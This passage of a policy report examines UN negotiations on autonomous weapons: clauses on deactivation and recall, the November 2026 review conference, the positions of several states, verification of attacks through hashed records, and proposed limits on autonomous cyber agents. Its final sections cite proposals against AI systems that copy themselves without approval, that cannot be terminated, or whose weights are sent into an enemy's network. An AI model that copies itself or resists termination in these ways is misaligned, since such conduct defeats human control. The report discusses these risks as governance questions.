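| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | During the final week | After the adoption on 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-acting mechanism | Ability to deactivate or neutralise | Not among the losses that France or Human Rights Watch listed |
| Duration and area | States should restrict both; no figures | Still no figures | Italy said practical measures remained; Panama regretted losing some guidance |
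| Machine learning | No significant change to mission parameters without a human | Türkiye still referred to a clause on mission parameters hours before the adoption | France listed limits on such changes as missing |

The deactivation clause probably survived in some form, but the evidence is indirect. The clause on mission parameters apparently disappeared on the last evening. That afternoon, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood the clause, according to the United Nations transcript. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, records France saying a week later that experts still had to discuss limits on a system changing its own parameters. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the report had lost important paragraphs.

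Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. It lists several deletions, and some of them affect recall:

- References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability are gone. Without a standard of reliability, a state could rely on a self-destruct mechanism that often fails.
- The text no longer refers to design and development. An officer can set a timer on the day of the launch but cannot add a receiver that the designers left out.
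- The text now covers only the law of war, not international law in general. This matters at a ceasefire, when the duty to spare an army truck comes mainly from the agreement between the two governments.

The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. The December version of the paragraph let states keep such weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

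The adopted definition covers any system capable of choosing and attacking targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. But the chair explained that it excludes attacks on a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation. The definition would cover a drone sent to find any truck in an area, but it might not cover one sent after a convoy that an officer had picked out. The owner could want to recall either drone.

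### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025). In August 2026, the campaign put the number at more than 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), and Human Rights Watch counted 76 after the September session. Of those 76 states, 70 were members of the convention, a majority of its 128 members.

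In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The figure comes from a Red Cross statement quoted by the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The year before, 156 states had voted for a resolution that asked only for work "with a view to future negotiation". Such resolutions are not binding, and even a large majority cannot overrule a single objection within the CCW.

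The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and met in Geneva for the seventh from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the conference president as saying that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop". CNA reports the agreed word as "elaborate".

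The conference ended early on 21 November. Its members gave the group of experts two more years to work out an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. But the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

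The revised protocol on mines took 31 months to enter into force. At that pace, even if the experts agree on a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028, it would not bind its first members until the middle of 2031.

### What governments want

The Red Cross, Austria, Brazil and Stop Killer Robots want a binding treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and limits the rest. Their best argument is that a commander needs to know before launch what is allowed, and that general principles leave too much to each army's lawyers. Austria warned in September that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

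The Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (ICRC, 2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the time a drone strikes it, whereas a tank would still be a military object. These rules would make recall less urgent, because fewer targets would become unlawful after launch, but weapons already released would still need to be recalled at a ceasefire.

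The United States prefers to explain how existing law applies and to agree on non-binding practical measures. In June 2025 it argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that the law of war does not require and that states understand differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. This objection has some force, because a treaty built on a phrase that means continuous supervision to one government and careful programming to another would constrain nobody, whereas engineers could use detailed guidance on testing and time limits. In September 2026 the American delegate also proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

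Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to choose how, and a state may choose a form of control without a stop function. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. This may be true if a machine that recognises tanks replaces a barrage across a whole field.

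China's position is harder to classify. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its position paper that year listed five features of such weapons, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. No other major power has made recall so central to its definition. But a state could avoid a ban based on this definition by fitting a stop function that hardly ever works in battle.

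Ukraine, a leader in using AI-guided drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in November, citing the Guardian. Türkiye opposes a binding treaty. India wants more discussion and warns against stigmatising the technology.

### Whether anyone could verify the limits

The December draft relies on states to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. It does not provide for foreign inspectors, and neither does the CCW's protocol on mines. Türkiye stated for the record that the September report should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

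Inspectors could check some limits by looking at the hardware. They could see whether a drone has an antenna and whether its fuze depends on a battery that runs down. If one drone in 20 had an altered fuze, they would have to open 59 drones at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered fuze.

Software is much harder to verify. A timer of eight hours and a timer of eight weeks may differ by one number in a file, and a technician can change it after the inspectors have left. Letting inspectors read the code would also reveal to a potential enemy what the drone recognises and how to deceive it.

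In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks afterwards instead. A state would record each attack and keep the record secret, but would immediately give an international body a hash, a short code calculated from the record. If the attack later looked suspicious, the state would hand over the record. The body would recalculate the hash, and a mismatch would show that somebody had altered the record.

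For recall, the record could contain the time of a stop order and the drone's response. A matching hash shows that the record has not changed since the state made it, but not that it was true to begin with. A drone that flies without a link and then blows up leaves no record of its last hour, so the method works worst for the weapons that are hardest to recall.

### Whether a treaty would bind the states most likely to break it

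Russia and the United States oppose binding rules and can block them within the CCW. Other governments could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. South Africa wants negotiations to begin, but in September it warned against moving them out of the CCW, because splitting the talks among several forums could deepen divisions. India prefers the CCW because its members include major military powers.

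Treaties that major powers reject can still have some effect. Members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But a government that fears an invasion will not readily give up a weapon that its enemy keeps. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

A rule on recall might survive this pressure better than a ban on autonomous weapons. A state that gives up autonomy loses attacks to jamming, so a state that cheats on a ban gains a real advantage. A drone that carries on when jammed but still obeys a genuine order to stop keeps nearly all of that advantage, and its owner has good reasons to want the stop function. The main temptation to break a recall rule would be to save money on receivers and keys, which is easier to resist than the fear of losing a war. A government close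 to defeat is again the exception.

### Whether existing law is enough

Existing law already forbids an army to release a weapon whose effects it cannot limit, as opponents of new rules rightly point out. But lawyers disagree about what the duty to cancel an unlawful attack requires when it comes to recall. The Red Cross told the experts that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, only control over its effects.

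Existing legal obligations also differ between states. Before the adoption, Türkiye said that the word "must" in the report would bind it only to its current obligations, which do not include Additional Protocol I. Guidance on existing law would leave such differences in place, whereas a new protocol could set one standard for all its members.

A protocol would improve on existing law only if it were more precise. The December clause would help a lawyer little more than the existing rules on precautions do, because it uses "and/or" and gives no figures for time or reliability. States can agree on exact figures, as they did in the protocol on mines, although that came 16 years after the first version of the convention.

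### Whether the text covers cyber weapons

The December draft does not mention cyber operations. It describes an autonomous weapon as a weapon combined with other technology so that the system finds, chooses and attacks targets by itself. That description covers the agent in the power grid only if software can be a weapon under a convention on conventional weapons. The convention's protocols all deal with physical weapons, such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers.

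The draft arguably covers cyber agents. It includes systems that damage objects without killing anyone, and it applies the law of war "regardless of the technology used", so it could cover an agent that wrecked a generator. But in September the chair removed the reference to technology from the equivalent paragraph, because some rules apply only to particular weapons. The negotiators' examples also concerned physical machines. A state would therefore find it easier to argue that its cyber agents are exempt than others would to argue that they are covered.

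Including cyber agents in the treaty would not help much without new clauses. A "defined perimeter" on a map would do little to limit a program that can cross a continent in a second. A cyber agent could satisfy the deactivation clause with an expiry date, but a copy running in different software might not have one.

### Proposals for limits on cyber agents

Proposals to restrict autonomous cyber agents have come mainly from companies and researchers. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" under which governments would keep their cyber weapons limited, precise and impossible to reuse. An agent would not meet the last condition if an enemy could capture its weights.

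In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval, and that none should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyber-attacks autonomously. The first rule would allow the agent in the example if an officer approved each copy, which is not practical inside an enemy's network. The second rule would ban the agent altogether.

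The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, which more than 200 prominent people signed, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include a ban on the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, and a ban on AI systems that nobody can terminate immediately once humans lose control of them. The second ban is stricter than the "and/or" wording in the CCW draft, because an expiry date would not satisfy it.

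Governments have agreed to more limited measures. In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed a set of voluntary norms, one of which is that states should not intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure. That norm is meant for peacetime, so it would not protect the grid in the example.

Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on such agents could work, because nobody can inspect a cyber weapon without learning which flaws it exploits. A narrower rule might avoid part of this problem. If states agreed never to send a model's weights into an enemy's network, each would have to run its agents from its own data centres, where it could switch them off. Nobody would have to inspect the weapon beforehand, since a violation would leave hundreds of gigabytes of weights on the victim's machines. The victim would still have to prove whose model it was, and would by then have a working copy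 of it.
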